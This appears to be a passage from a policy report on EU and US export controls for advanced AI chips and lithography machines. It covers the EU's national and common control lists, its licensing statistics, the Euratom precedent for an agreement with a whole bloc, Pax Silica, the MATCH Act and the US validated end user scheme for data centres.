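*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) eventually added immersion machines to the common list. Its new entry sets K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres for the same machine. The entry covers only machines that align one printed layer with the next to within 1.50 nanometres. The two older ASML models are less precise than that, so the Netherlands still needed its own list to control them.

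### How one member's list can bind another's exporters

Article 9 of the regulation lets member states control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. They must notify the Commission, which publishes all the national lists together. Each list applies to exports from the state that adopted it. In late 2023, for example, a trader in Dresden could have bought a used immersion lithography machine from a German chip factory and sold it to Shanghai without a Dutch licence, because the exporter was German.

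Article 10 is meant to close this gap. It makes a licence compulsory in Germany too if the Commission has published the Dutch list and the German office has told the trader that the machine may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. The Dutch entry thus gives the German office a legal basis to intervene, but the trader doesn't have to apply on its own initiative, so Article 10 has no effect if the office hasn't heard of the sale.

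That may be enough for lithography machines, which are so large and rare that a licensing office could well learn of a sale. An office is less likely to hear about a pallet of AI servers in time to write to the exporter.

*EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) reports that the compilation published in July 2026 contains lists from three member states. The Dutch list covers equipment for making semiconductors. The Spanish list includes quantum computers, surveillance systems and some chipmaking equipment, and the Finnish list covers high-performance processors, including GPUs. The Finnish entry can add controls only on processors that the common list leaves out, because Article 9 does not apply to items already in Annex I.

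A company with sites in several countries has to follow each country's list, and the same product may need a licence in Helsinki but not in Tallinn. A member that adopts controls first also puts its own exporters at a disadvantage. But the Dutch controls were in force more than two years before the EU adopted comparable ones. If members had been unable to act alone, only American rules would have controlled those machines in the EU in the meantime.

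### The 2024 White Paper and its results

In January 2024 the Commission published a White Paper with four main proposals: adding items to the common list when the international regimes had failed to agree on them, creating a forum for senior officials, coordinating new national lists, and evaluating the regulation early. The public consultation received only 23 replies.

The first proposal has produced the most. The Commission acted under Article 17(1), which limits it to commitments accepted in the regimes. On May 23, 2025, the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these commitments as enough to add items that the Arrangement itself had not adopted. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that this was the first time the EU had listed items without agreement in the regimes. The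 new items have codes in a new "500" series, so the entry for AI chips is 3A501.

This is a clever solution, but its legal basis is open to challenge. A promise EU governments make to one another is arguably not a commitment they accepted as members of Wassenaar, even though all but one are members. An exporter who was refused a licence could argue that the Commission had exceeded its powers. Neither the Council nor the Parliament objected to the update, which makes a challenge less likely to succeed, but their lack of objection could not create a legal basis if none existed.

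The route also seems to depend on unanimity, since the Commission relied on all members having accepted the commitments. If so, any member state can stop the EU from adding a chip, although Russia no longer can. This is a real risk, given how long Hungary and Slovakia held up the EU's sanctions package against Russia in 2026.

Progress on the other proposals has been slower. In 2025 the Commission issued a recommendation on coordinating national lists, under which members can voluntarily share information about their use of Articles 9 and 10. A member can therefore still act without warning the others. The Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* for the early evaluation opened on July 23, 2026, only seven weeks before the period in which the regulation already required one.

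### Which AI chips are on the list

The first update to cover advanced AI chips took effect on November 15, 2025. It applies to any integrated circuit with a TPP of 6,000 or more, compared with 4,800 under the US rules. A companion entry covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. The EU copied the American definition of TPP almost word for word.

The text gives two examples of performance that meets the threshold of 6,000, and one is wrong. The first, 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, is correct because 750 × 8 = 6,000. The second is 300 trillion at 16 bits, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800, the American threshold. The correct figure at 16 bits is 375 trillion. It looks as if somebody took both examples from the US rule and updated only one.

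The error affects at least one well-known chip, Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,000. The chip is below the EU threshold according to the formula but above it according to the example. The formula should prevail because it is part of the definition, which the example only illustrates.

The 2025 entry also lacks the American performance density test, which covers small, efficient chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The last chip in the table is a hypothetical one with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of logic silicon, for a density of about 6.7.

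| Chip | TPP | Above the US thresholds? | On the EU list of November 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 140,000 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| A100 | about 5,000 | Yes | No |
| Small, dense chip | 2,000 | Yes | No |

The Commission adopted a second update on September 14, 2026, and the Council and the Parliament had two months to object. According to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export-control software maker AEB, the update appeared in the Official Journal on November 19 and took effect the next day. Bollhalder points out in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (2026) that it again goes beyond what the international regimes have agreed.

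This update expands the range of integrated circuits under entry 3A501, so one or both of the "No" answers in the table may have changed. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists chips with "one or more digital processing units" among the additions. Those words were already in the 2025 entry, so the update presumably changed the technical parameters. Neither The Brussels Times nor AEB gives a new TPP threshold. The update also adds more chipmaking equipment, including tools for inspecting EUV masks and cleaning single wafers.

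Even with a lower EU threshold, the two systems would differ. A listed chip needs an EU authorisation for every destination outside the EU, although a general authorisation suffices for close partners. The American requirement depends on the destination country and where the buyer is headquartered. A Frankfurt company shipping H100s to an ordinary buyer in Chile normally needs a German licence but not an American one. The same company needs only an American licence to ship them to the Warsaw subsidiary of a Shenzhen group.

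### What the licensing offices approve and refuse

EU members authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024, up from €71 billion in 2023. The 2024 total was 3 percent of the EU's goods exports. It covers 18,549 individual licences and more than 110,000 uses of general authorisations, most of which involve no case-by-case decision.

| Type of authorisation, 2024 | Number | Value | Share of value |
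|---|---|---|---|
| Global | not given separately | €36.5 billion | 47% |
| Individual | 18,549 | €24 billion | 31% |
| EU general | 89,388 | €9 billion | 12% |

The offices reported 487 refusals, fewer than in the year before, worth about €0.2 billion. There was one refusal for every 38 individual licences. Companies often drop a doubtful sale or ask for informal advice before applying, so a low refusal rate does not necessarily mean that the offices are lenient. China was the largest destination for individual licences, at €9.6 billion, or 36 percent of their value.

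Members also reported 270 breaches of the rules, up from 192 in 2023, and imposed 144 penalties, up from 122. These increases could reflect more violations or better detection. The number of staff working on the controls stayed about the same.

The Commission publishes some figures by member for licensed transfers within the EU. Hungary received the most, at €704 million, followed by France (€507 million), Belgium (€458 million), Germany (€324 million) and the Netherlands (€234 million). This trade probably included no ordinary AI servers. Annex IV includes many nuclear items, which may explain why the top three recipients all have nuclear power plants.

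These statistics are of limited use for judging the chip controls. Nearly half of the authorised value falls under global licences, for which the Commission has no precise breakdown by item or destination. If a company used a global licence to sell servers in ten countries, the EU totals would not show how many went to each. The figures also appear late. The report on 2024 is dated June 25, 2026, so at that pace the report on 2026, the first full year with AI chips on the list, will appear in mid-2028. By then companies may have replaced the chips it covers with others several times as powerful.

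### Should one office decide for the whole EU?

Goods licensed for export by one member state can leave the EU through any of the 27. If Hungary's licensing office approves the sale of a server and the buyer passes it on to Russia, then Poland and Latvia bear at least as much of the risk as Hungary, but they have no vote on the licence. A central licensing authority would consider every member's interests. It would also end the incentive to route a sale through the member with the most lenient office.

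AI servers are complicated, and a single office could also employ specialists that Malta or Estonia cannot afford. It would notice if a buyer in Belgrade ordered ten servers from distributors in each of five member states. At present, members systematically share their refusals but not every application, so five national offices could each approve what looks like a modest order.

Member states have reasons to keep licensing decisions national. A licensing office often relies on information from its country's intelligence service, or from an ally that shared it on condition that it not be passed on. Governments would hesitate to share it with an EU office that serves 27 states, some of which they distrust. National offices also know their exporters. The Dutch office has dealt with ASML for many years, and an EU office would have to build that expertise from nothing.

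The consequences of a refusal can also fall on one country. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) warns that the Netherlands could face Chinese retaliation if the MATCH Act, a US bill aimed partly at ASML, forced the company to stop servicing machines in China. A Dutch minister can reasonably object to leaving such a decision to an office that would not answer to Dutch voters. But China can put pressure on the Netherlands partly because the decision is Dutch, and would find it harder to single out one country if the whole EU had refused.

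A central office would also have to approve 18,549 individual licences a year, or about 74 every working day, most of them for machine tools, chemicals and other goods that have nothing to do with AI. Centralising all these licences to deal with a few sensitive technologies would slow down much harmless trade.

The law is probably a smaller obstacle to a central EU licensing authority than the politics. The rulings in *Werner* and *Leifer* placed export controls within trade policy, on which the Council can usually legislate by qualified majority. Member states would still invoke their responsibility for national security, and it is hard to imagine Germany or France letting an EU official overrule them on a sale they considered dangerous. The Commission's White Paper didn't propose a central authority.

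A narrower reform would keep most of the benefits. The regulation already lets the member state where the goods are located veto an export. The EU could extend that veto to every member for large exports of AI servers, so that Poland could stop a Hungarian sale wherever the servers were. Members could object without disclosing their intelligence, and national offices would still handle the 74 licences a day. Some governments might use the veto for commercial or political ends, so any member that objected would at least have to give the others a general reason.

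Neither reform would do much about smuggling, because smugglers do not apply for licences and customs checks would remain as uneven as they are now. Better licensing helps with buyers who apply and exporters who want to stay within the law. The Commission could use the evaluation now under way to propose changes, and the regulation gives it until September 2028 to report.

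## Agreements with a whole bloc

The United States could control chips at the EU's outer border and leave shipments between member states, such as from Frankfurt to Warsaw, uncontrolled. All 27 members would count as one destination, so moving servers between them would no longer be a re-export, while a sale to Belgrade, outside the EU, could still need permission. BIS could make this change alone with a short amendment to its regulations, but it would then depend on 27 customs services and at least as many licensing offices that have made no commitments to it. An agreement with the EU could secure those commitments.

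### What the two sides would have to settle

If the Commission signs for the EU alone, the agreement binds every member at once. Members often insist on signing too when an agreement touches their own powers, and then each of them has to ratify it. The EU signed its trade agreement with Canada in 2016, and about ten members had still not ratified it in 2025, although most of it has applied provisionally since 2017.

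National officials would enforce the agreement in either case, because the Commission has no customs officers and issues no export licences. The United States would want some way to check their work, using either EU inspectors or its own.

The hardest term to write is the one on default. Suppose servers keep disappearing from one small member. If the United States can only suspend the whole agreement, Germany loses its supply because of a failure elsewhere, and everyone knows that Washington will hesitate to do it. If it can suspend the small member alone, chips moving between that member and the rest of the bloc need border controls again.

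For the EU, free movement between members is the main reason to sign. The two sides could still exclude some goods, such as very large shipments, from free movement.

### How Euratom became a single party

Agreements on nuclear material are the best precedent. The European Commission runs the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has the same members as the EU but is legally separate, with its own treaty from 1957. The US Atomic Energy Act allows nuclear cooperation with a "group of nations" as well as with a single nation, and the United States has had agreements with Euratom since 1958.

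In 1978 Congress demanded stricter terms from all nuclear trading partners, including American consent before they reprocessed US-origin spent fuel to separate out the plutonium. Euratom resisted, since France and Britain had large reprocessing industries. Presidents kept the trade going with yearly waivers from 1980 until the two sides signed the current agreement in November 1995. The old agreement expired that December and the new one took effect in April 1996, leaving a gap of more than three months.

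The two sides compromised on reprocessing. The United States consented in advance to reprocessing at facilities on an agreed list, but kept the right to suspend that consent in exceptional circumstances. The agreement ran for 30 years at first and continues in five-year periods unless one side gives notice.

Euratom had 15 members when its agreement with the United States took effect and now has 27. Poland, Latvia and the other new members came under the agreement when they joined, and the United States did not sort them into tiers. Britain had to negotiate its own agreement when it left Euratom.

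### American uranium in Germany and Sweden

Suppose an American company sells low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, to a factory in Germany, which makes it into fuel rods for a reactor in Sweden.

| Step | What US rules require | What happens in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium goes to the German factory | Export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Euratom's Supply Agency concludes the contract; the factory reports the delivery |
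| Fuel goes on to Sweden | No further consent | Sender and receiver both report the move to the Commission |
| The Swedish operator sells fuel outside the EU | American consent, sometimes given in advance | Export licence from the Swedish authorities; report to the Commission |

A European cloud company would want the arrangement in the second row for its lorry to Warsaw. The United States can accept this arrangement because the Commission receives two reports of each movement and can ask questions if they don't match. The reports also record which material carries obligations to the United States, so that material can still be traced after several transfers.

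Even within the nuclear common market, the material that is easiest to turn into a bomb does not move freely between members. Separated plutonium and uranium enriched above 20 percent are in Annex IV of the EU's dual-use regulation, so sending them from one member to another requires a licence.

Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission. The treaty gives them access at all times to places, data and people dealing with civil nuclear material, and the Commission can get an order from the EU's Court of Justice if somebody refuses them entry. The inspectors compare a plant's records with the material physically there. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body outside the EU, also check the material, so the United States does not have to rely on Europe's checks alone.

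The Commission can penalise the company that breaks the rules without penalising its country. It may issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 it put a German fuel factory under administration after the factory shipped uranium to the United States without declaring it.

The Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear material, though in practice buyers and sellers negotiate the terms and send them to the agency for signature. The Community also legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use. This ownership has little day-to-day effect, because power companies have an unlimited right to use what they hold, but it makes taking material away from a company that misuses it easier to justify.

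A breach by one member state remains hard to deal with. US law requires the president to stop nuclear exports to any nation or group of nations that materially violates its agreement, unless the president waives the ban. The president might therefore have to choose between cutting off all of Euratom and excusing a serious breach. The Commission's power to penalize companies makes that choice less likely to arise, because the Commission can act on a breach before it becomes a dispute between governments.

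### Which of these conditions hold for chips

| | Civil nuclear material | AI chips in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| One party that can sign | Euratom | The EU, probably, under its trade powers |
| Central record of moves between members | Yes | No |
| Inspectors from Brussels | Yes | No |
| Outside inspectors | IAEA | None; BIS checks some shipments with the host's cooperation |
| Penalties on companies from Brussels | Yes | No; each member sets its own |
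| Public body in every purchase | Supply Agency | None |
| Use from a distance | Impossible | Routine |

The EU could create most of what is missing. A regulation could require data centres above a certain size to report their chips, and any movement of them, to the Commission, and a small inspectorate could check the reports. If the EU adopted the threshold of 12 million TPP from BIS's remote-access rule, reporting would start at 95 H100 servers. The Frankfurt company, with a hundred servers, would be just above the threshold, and most businesses with a few AI servers would not have to report. Because a company could stay below the threshold by splitting its servers between sites, the regulation would have to count all the servers each owner has.

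Chips are easier to account for than uranium in some ways. A fuel factory's records never balance exactly because it handles powder, some of which sticks to pipes and filters. Servers can be counted individually and have serial numbers. Small losses of chips also matter much less. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas eight H100s make up one server and pose no danger. A chip inspectorate could therefore ignore small thefts and look for losses of hundreds of chips.

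Nuclear fuel can only be used where it is, but a company in Shenzhen could rent AI chips in Europe and use them remotely. An inspector who confirmed that all the servers were in place would still not know who was using them. A copy of the Euratom system would therefore address diversion but not remote rental, unless the EU also required providers to report their large customers.

A nuclear agreement can also last for decades because uranium doesn't change, but the TPP of the best chips rose about ninefold between the H100 and Rubin. A fixed threshold from 1995, or even from 2022, would be useless by now, so a chip agreement needs a way to revise its thresholds without renegotiating the whole text.

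The Euratom precedent may only partly apply to AI chips. The Community's founders gave it these powers when civil nuclear industries were young and mostly in government hands, and when the United States was almost the only supplier of enriched uranium to the West. A data centre industry with thousands of private customers would resist inspectors far more. But Europe now depends on American designers for nearly all its advanced AI chips, which gives the United States much the same bargaining power as it had in 1958.

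### The $40 billion promise

The EU and the United States came closest to a bargain over chips in their joint trade statement of August 21, 2025. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt and maintain "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States", to stop technology leaking to destinations of concern. The United States would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place.

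$40 billion would buy about 133,000 servers with eight H100s each, or just over a million chips, assuming a price of $300,000 per server. That is about 20 times as many chips as the AI Diffusion Rule would have let Poland import over three years.

The statement isn't legally binding and omits most of the terms an agreement needs. It was made on behalf of the whole EU, but it doesn't specify who would check the security requirements or what would happen if one member ignored them. It also sets no deadline for the purchases and no way to count them. The Commission buys few chips itself and cannot order a French or Polish company to buy any.

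Public purchases on this scale are still some way off. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports that the EU's supercomputing agency opened a call in July 2026 for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres with public support. The agency expects to choose the builders in early 2027, and operations are due to start within 18 months of that choice. The Commission hopes that up to €10 billion of public money will attract at least €20 billion from investors. Some of this will go to buildings and power, so the gigafactories alone would probably not spend $40 billion on chips. Meanwhile, private companies are buying chips for their own reasons. The French developer Mistral used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its European data centres to train a preview of its latest model.

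In June 2026 the European Commission proposed giving European suppliers an advantage when governments buy cloud and AI services for their most sensitive work, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*. The proposal is part of a package meant to reduce dependence on American and Asian technology, but it does not contradict the EU's 2025 promise, because European cloud companies can still use American chips.

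On security, the EU put advanced AI chips on its common control list in November 2025, using a definition of performance copied from the American rules. The listing followed from commitments the members had made in May, three months before the joint statement, rather than from the statement itself. The EU has since added more chips and equipment. Its requirements are still only partly in line with the American ones, because it has no control on renting chips to Chinese-owned companies and no headquarters test.

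The United States had little left to offer in return. It had already announced the end of the Diffusion Rule when the two sides issued the statement. An ordinary buyer in any EU member can now import AI chips without an American destination licence, so the EU has much less reason to accept inspections. That would change if the Commerce Secretary added an EU member to the list of risky countries.

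### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Governments join by signing a declaration. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU on June 25, 2026.

Several EU members have also signed individually. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times that relays European and British reports, says Finland and Sweden joined before the EU. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) names the Netherlands, Germany and Greece alongside the EU in June. At least five members are therefore in Pax Silica both individually and through the Commission, and the others may be in it only through the Commission. All of the five except Greece had been in the first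 tier of the Diffusion Rule.

Double membership does little harm in a political declaration, and Tao notes that the Commission confirmed this one is not legally binding. In a chip agreement, double membership would be a problem, because if Germany and the EU made different promises to Washington, a company in Frankfurt would not know which promise applied to its servers. The nuclear agreement avoids this by having a single party on the European side.

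French critics called the coalition an attempt to "colonize Europe" and said it went against the EU's goal of depending less on foreign technology. The EU still signed in June, but the next document was more demanding.

On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. None of them is an EU member. The signatories promise to protect "sensitive technologies" (including goods, software, materials and know-how) and "critical infrastructure" (including ports, energy networks and digital platforms). They also call for stronger enforcement of national protection policies and propose five working groups, including one on security.

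Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported before the ceremony that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Euronews and the Financial Times, adds that some members wanted objective criteria for what counts as sensitive. They worried that Washington could otherwise press them into new restrictions by labelling another technology sensitive. They also remembered the Diffusion Rule, which had divided EU members without consulting them.

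The two sides disagreed about the name of the technology. The United States wanted the term "super intelligence" in the text. The Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood this as "artificial intelligence", the term its AI law defines. The final text has a footnote to that effect for some participants.

The members authorised the Commission to negotiate on November 11, four days before the ceremony, but it did not get permission to sign in time. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign later that week, as 凤凰网 also reports. The delay seems to have come more from coordination among the members than from a refusal.

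The declaration contains no common control list and no binding export restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) adds that the declaration leaves open how the signatories will carry out their commitments. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, which does not mean the money has been appropriated. A separate project, closer to enforcement, would pay up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that compares cargo manifests with customs declarations and other shipping records to find suspicious consignments. A similar system at Rotterdam and Hamburg would help a bloc agreement more than another declaration would, though it would not track goods moving between members.

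Singapore's experience gives European governments little reason to expect much in return for signing. Singapore signed on November 15, and four days later BIS published the rule that named it as a country with a high risk of diversion. The State Department and BIS may have had good reasons for these decisions, but a government that joins a coalition for trusted partners will expect its membership to weigh in its favor when another department draws up a list of high-risk countries.

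### The MATCH Act and the case for compulsion

The United States can also apply its rules directly to European companies without an agreement. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, if Congress passes it, would do so for makers of chipmaking machines, above all ASML.

Reiners explains that the bill would hold ASML to the same restrictions as its American competitors, under threat of US sanctions. In effect, ASML could not sell new machines to China, which provides about a fifth of its revenue, or honour its contracts to service the machines already there. The sales ban would stop Chinese factories from growing. Because lithography machines need regular adjustment and spare parts, the servicing ban would also gradually make the factories' existing machines less useful.

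The bill looked unlikely to pass until revelations in November about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company under US investigation. Congress may now attach it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. The White House would still decide how strictly to apply it.

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls as a matter of sovereignty. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua. Several ministers raised the matter with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own stake because the optics company Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič, who made the "no leakage" claim at the same meeting, said controls between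 allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

Those who favour compulsion can point to how long allies took to follow the United States, which restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022. The Netherlands controlled ASML's better immersion machines 11 months later, and the EU's common list did not match those controls until November 2025. In the meantime, American companies lost Chinese orders, and Chinese factories could stock up on European machines. An ally that can wait has little reason to hurry, particularly if its leading company profits from the delay. The United States also has the means to insist, since ASML makes some of its light sources in San Diego and would suffer badly without American parts.

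American pressure on other countries has partly worked without a law to compel them. The Dutch controls of 2023 followed months of such pressure. When BIS extended its reach over foreign chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, so the two countries faced less American interference in return for cooperating. The MATCH Act would weaken this reward, because a country that had done much of what the United States asked would still face American rules for the rest.

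Reiners warns that strong-arming Europe would strengthen its anti-American and pro-Chinese politicians. Reiners also points out that European governments do not share the American wish to hold back Chinese AI, and that Europe benefits when Chinese developers compete with the closed models of American laboratories. This difference in aims is a serious problem for a voluntary agreement too. The two sides can agree on a list of goods, but they will interpret doubtful cases differently, and the EU's licensing offices would decide those cases. Reiners still sees room for a deal in which Europe matches its tougher talk on China with concrete measures, including better coordination.

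The Dutch and the Commission oppose the bill for different reasons. If export controls are a matter of Dutch sovereignty, an EU agreement intrudes on it almost as much as a US law. Šefčovič's offer to coordinate assumes that the EU has authority over export controls. The Netherlands would have to give up some of the independence it is now defending before the Commission could sign an agreement that bound ASML. It might do so more readily for AI chips, which no Dutch company sells on a scale comparable to ASML's sales.

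### Could the EU keep such an agreement?

A bloc can be slow to act. The Commission missed a signing ceremony by days, and the EU took three years longer than the United States to list AI chips. But a bloc agreement would need a slow decision only once. After that, a joint technical committee could adjust the thresholds every year, or the agreement could tie them to the best chips on sale. The United States has been inconsistent too. It announced the Diffusion Rule, withdrew it four months later, and took another 18 months to remove it from its regulations.

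Vetoes are a smaller obstacle legally than politically. The Council can usually approve a trade agreement by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 members with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The European Parliament must also consent. One government cannot block an agreement in the Council under this rule, but a group of at least four can if it represents more than 35 percent of the population. The six governments that opposed the MATCH Act on November 30 represent about 45 percent, so a chip agreement that they consider equivalent to that bill will not pass. If lawyers concluded that the agreement was mainly about foreign policy, every member would have a veto.

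An outvoted member would also have to use its own customs officers to enforce rules it had opposed, and it could do so slowly without openly refusing. The Commission can take a member to court for this, but such cases last years, and by then a cluster of chips is out of date.

The division of powers between Brussels and the member states need not prevent a chip agreement. Euratom's powers are also limited. Its safeguards do not cover material for defence purposes, and member states are responsible for protecting nuclear sites against theft and attack. The United States accepted both limits because the agreement specified who was responsible for what. A chip agreement could similarly leave licences and arrests to the member states and give the Commission the register and the inspectors.

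The untrusted member is harder to deal with, partly for reasons of arithmetic. Suppose each of the 27 members has only a 1 percent chance in any year of a serious failure, such as losing a large cluster to a forbidden user, and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure somewhere in the EU is then:

1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24%

Over five years, the chance that at least one member fails rises to about 74 percent, so an agreement that one failure can end would probably not last that long, even with 27 fairly reliable members. If one member had a 10 percent chance of failing each year and the rest stayed at 1 percent, the yearly chance of at least one failure would rise to about 31 percent. Removing the weakest member therefore helps, but most of the risk comes from having so many members.

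The parties would need responses short of ending the agreement. The Commission could first penalise the company and bar it from receiving chips anywhere in the EU. If the member state's authorities had been negligent, inspectors from Brussels could take over checks at the country's large data centres, at the country's expense. If that failed, the United States could stop direct shipments to those data centres until the inspectors were satisfied. This would divide the single market, but the country would know why it had been restricted and how to get the restriction lifted, which Portugal and Poland did not know under the Diffusion Rule.

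The EU could also add large chip shipments between members to Annex IV, which already covers plutonium. A company moving 2,000 H100s from Frankfurt to Warsaw would then need a European licence, while one moving eight would not. This would bring back a small part of the EU's internal border controls, but the EU would make that decision itself and apply it equally to all members.

### Blocs without a Commission

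ASEAN, Mercosur and the Gulf Cooperation Council have no body like the Commission, which has inspectors and can penalise companies in every member state. But Argentina and Brazil, the two largest members of Mercosur, have shown that neighbours can verify each other without one. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, to account for their nuclear material. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects both. Neither government is likely to be lenient, because each has a strong interest in what the other is doing.

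Mutual nuclear inspection works for Argentina and Brazil because they are two rivals of similar size. It would be harder to copy in ASEAN, where ten or more governments that make a point of not interfering in each other's affairs would have to inspect one another. Singapore and Malaysia might manage it for the data centres on either side of their strait. The United States has still kept separate nuclear agreements with Argentina and Brazil.

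Pax Silica also admits individual members of these unions. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, while the other four Gulf Cooperation Council members did not. Tao reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state behind the coalition, said in June that Argentina would join that week.

Kazakhstan joined on the same day as the EU. Three weeks later, it became a founding signatory of China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as EconoTimes notes. It belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, so goods can travel from Kazakhstan to Russia with few checks. An agreement with the whole union is not feasible because Russia, its largest member, is the one the United States most wants to keep chips from. Kazakhstan can promise to control its own exports, but it has given up most of the customs border where it would enforce those controls.

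## Licensing firms instead of countries

An agreement with a bloc depends on all its members, including the one that enforces it worst. Approving individual companies avoids part of that problem, because a data centre can be well guarded even if the customs service around it is weak. The United States has approved foreign companies this way since 2007, beginning with industrial technology for factories in China and India. BIS calls an approved company a validated end user. According to BIS's guide, *Validated End-User Program*, any supplier may ship such a company the items it is approved to receive as soon as it orders them. The orders don't need individual licences, so the company doesn't have to wonder whether each one will be granted.

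### How a data centre became a validated end user

BIS extended the Validated End User scheme to data centres in October 2024. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) covered sites in any country to which exports of advanced AI chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* gives the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Vietnam as examples. German and Polish companies had no use for the scheme at the time, because exports of these chips to their countries didn't need a licence.

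The company, or a supplier on its behalf, first sent BIS a list of the chips and other items it wanted. It had to name its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and disclose any business or corporate links to organisations on US export-control and sanctions lists. There was no fixed limit on foreign ownership. The company also had to explain who could enter the building, who could log in, how much computing power each use required and how it would keep out banned suppliers' equipment.

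The country still mattered because the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe, and officials considered the quality of the country's export controls. A good company could therefore fail to qualify if the host government did not cooperate.

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with other agencies, reviewed the application and could ask to inspect the site first. If the committee agreed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions, which could include a limit on the computing power supplied to particular countries or companies. BIS then added the data centre's name and location to the regulations, and shipments could begin.

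After that, the company had to report every six months on its chips, their use and its customers. American officials could inspect its records and premises. The first report each year was due on July 15, so six months could pass before any report showed that a server had vanished in early January. The company had to disclose important changes sooner, and BIS could revise, suspend or withdraw its approval at any time.

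The approval applied to particular data centres. A company could move chips between its approved sites in one country but needed separate permission to send them abroad. This would be a serious drawback in a single market, where a company with approved sites in Frankfurt and Warsaw would expect to run them as one business.

BIS expected only about ten applications, so it evidently had a few large operators in mind.

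### Universal and national status

Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule split the data-centre scheme into universal and national status. Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of its 18 trusted partners. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that one approval would let a company build around the world, except in arms-embargoed countries. National status covered only specified locations. Companies from nearly anywhere else could apply for it, according to the BIS notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.

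| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | United States or a Tier 1 partner | Anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries |
| Sites covered | Worldwide, with the same exceptions | Specified locations |
| Main limit | At most 25% of the company's AI computing power outside Tier 1, and at most 7% in any one Tier 2 country | About 320,000 H100s over two years |
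| Extra limit for American companies | At least 50% in the United States | None |

The 7 percent and 320,000 figures come from the White House fact sheet. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the 50 percent minimum as a way to keep the training of the largest models in the United States.

Percentage limits favour large companies. An American company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Poland, more than the 50,000 that all unapproved buyers in Poland could have imported under the national cap. A German company with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 there. It could have bought more than that each year under the exemption for small orders, without any special status.

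With National status, a single large Polish company could have bought more than six times Poland's cap. Most of the division between Germany and Poland would therefore have disappeared for companies that passed the review, but smaller Polish companies would still have had to share the cap.

An applicant needed either a record of meeting security standards or a credible plan to meet them, according to *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, CustomsMobile's copy of the vetting guidelines. The same applied to respect for human rights.

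These provisions stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, reports that BIS then removed the whole validated end user framework for data centres. If Gayed is right, BIS chose not to restore the 2024 version, which predated the Diffusion Rule, and a foreign data centre company that needs permission must now apply for ordinary licences.

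Besides the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's licence exemption for manufacturing advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster notes. The original scheme for factories in China and India was in the same section of the regulations as the data-centre scheme, but Gayed reports the removal of only the data-centre part.

### Two identical data centres in Malaysia

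BIS now exempts companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent from the licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries on the November list, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. It does not examine the companies' security. Gayed says the reports are monthly and the first cycle began on December 1.

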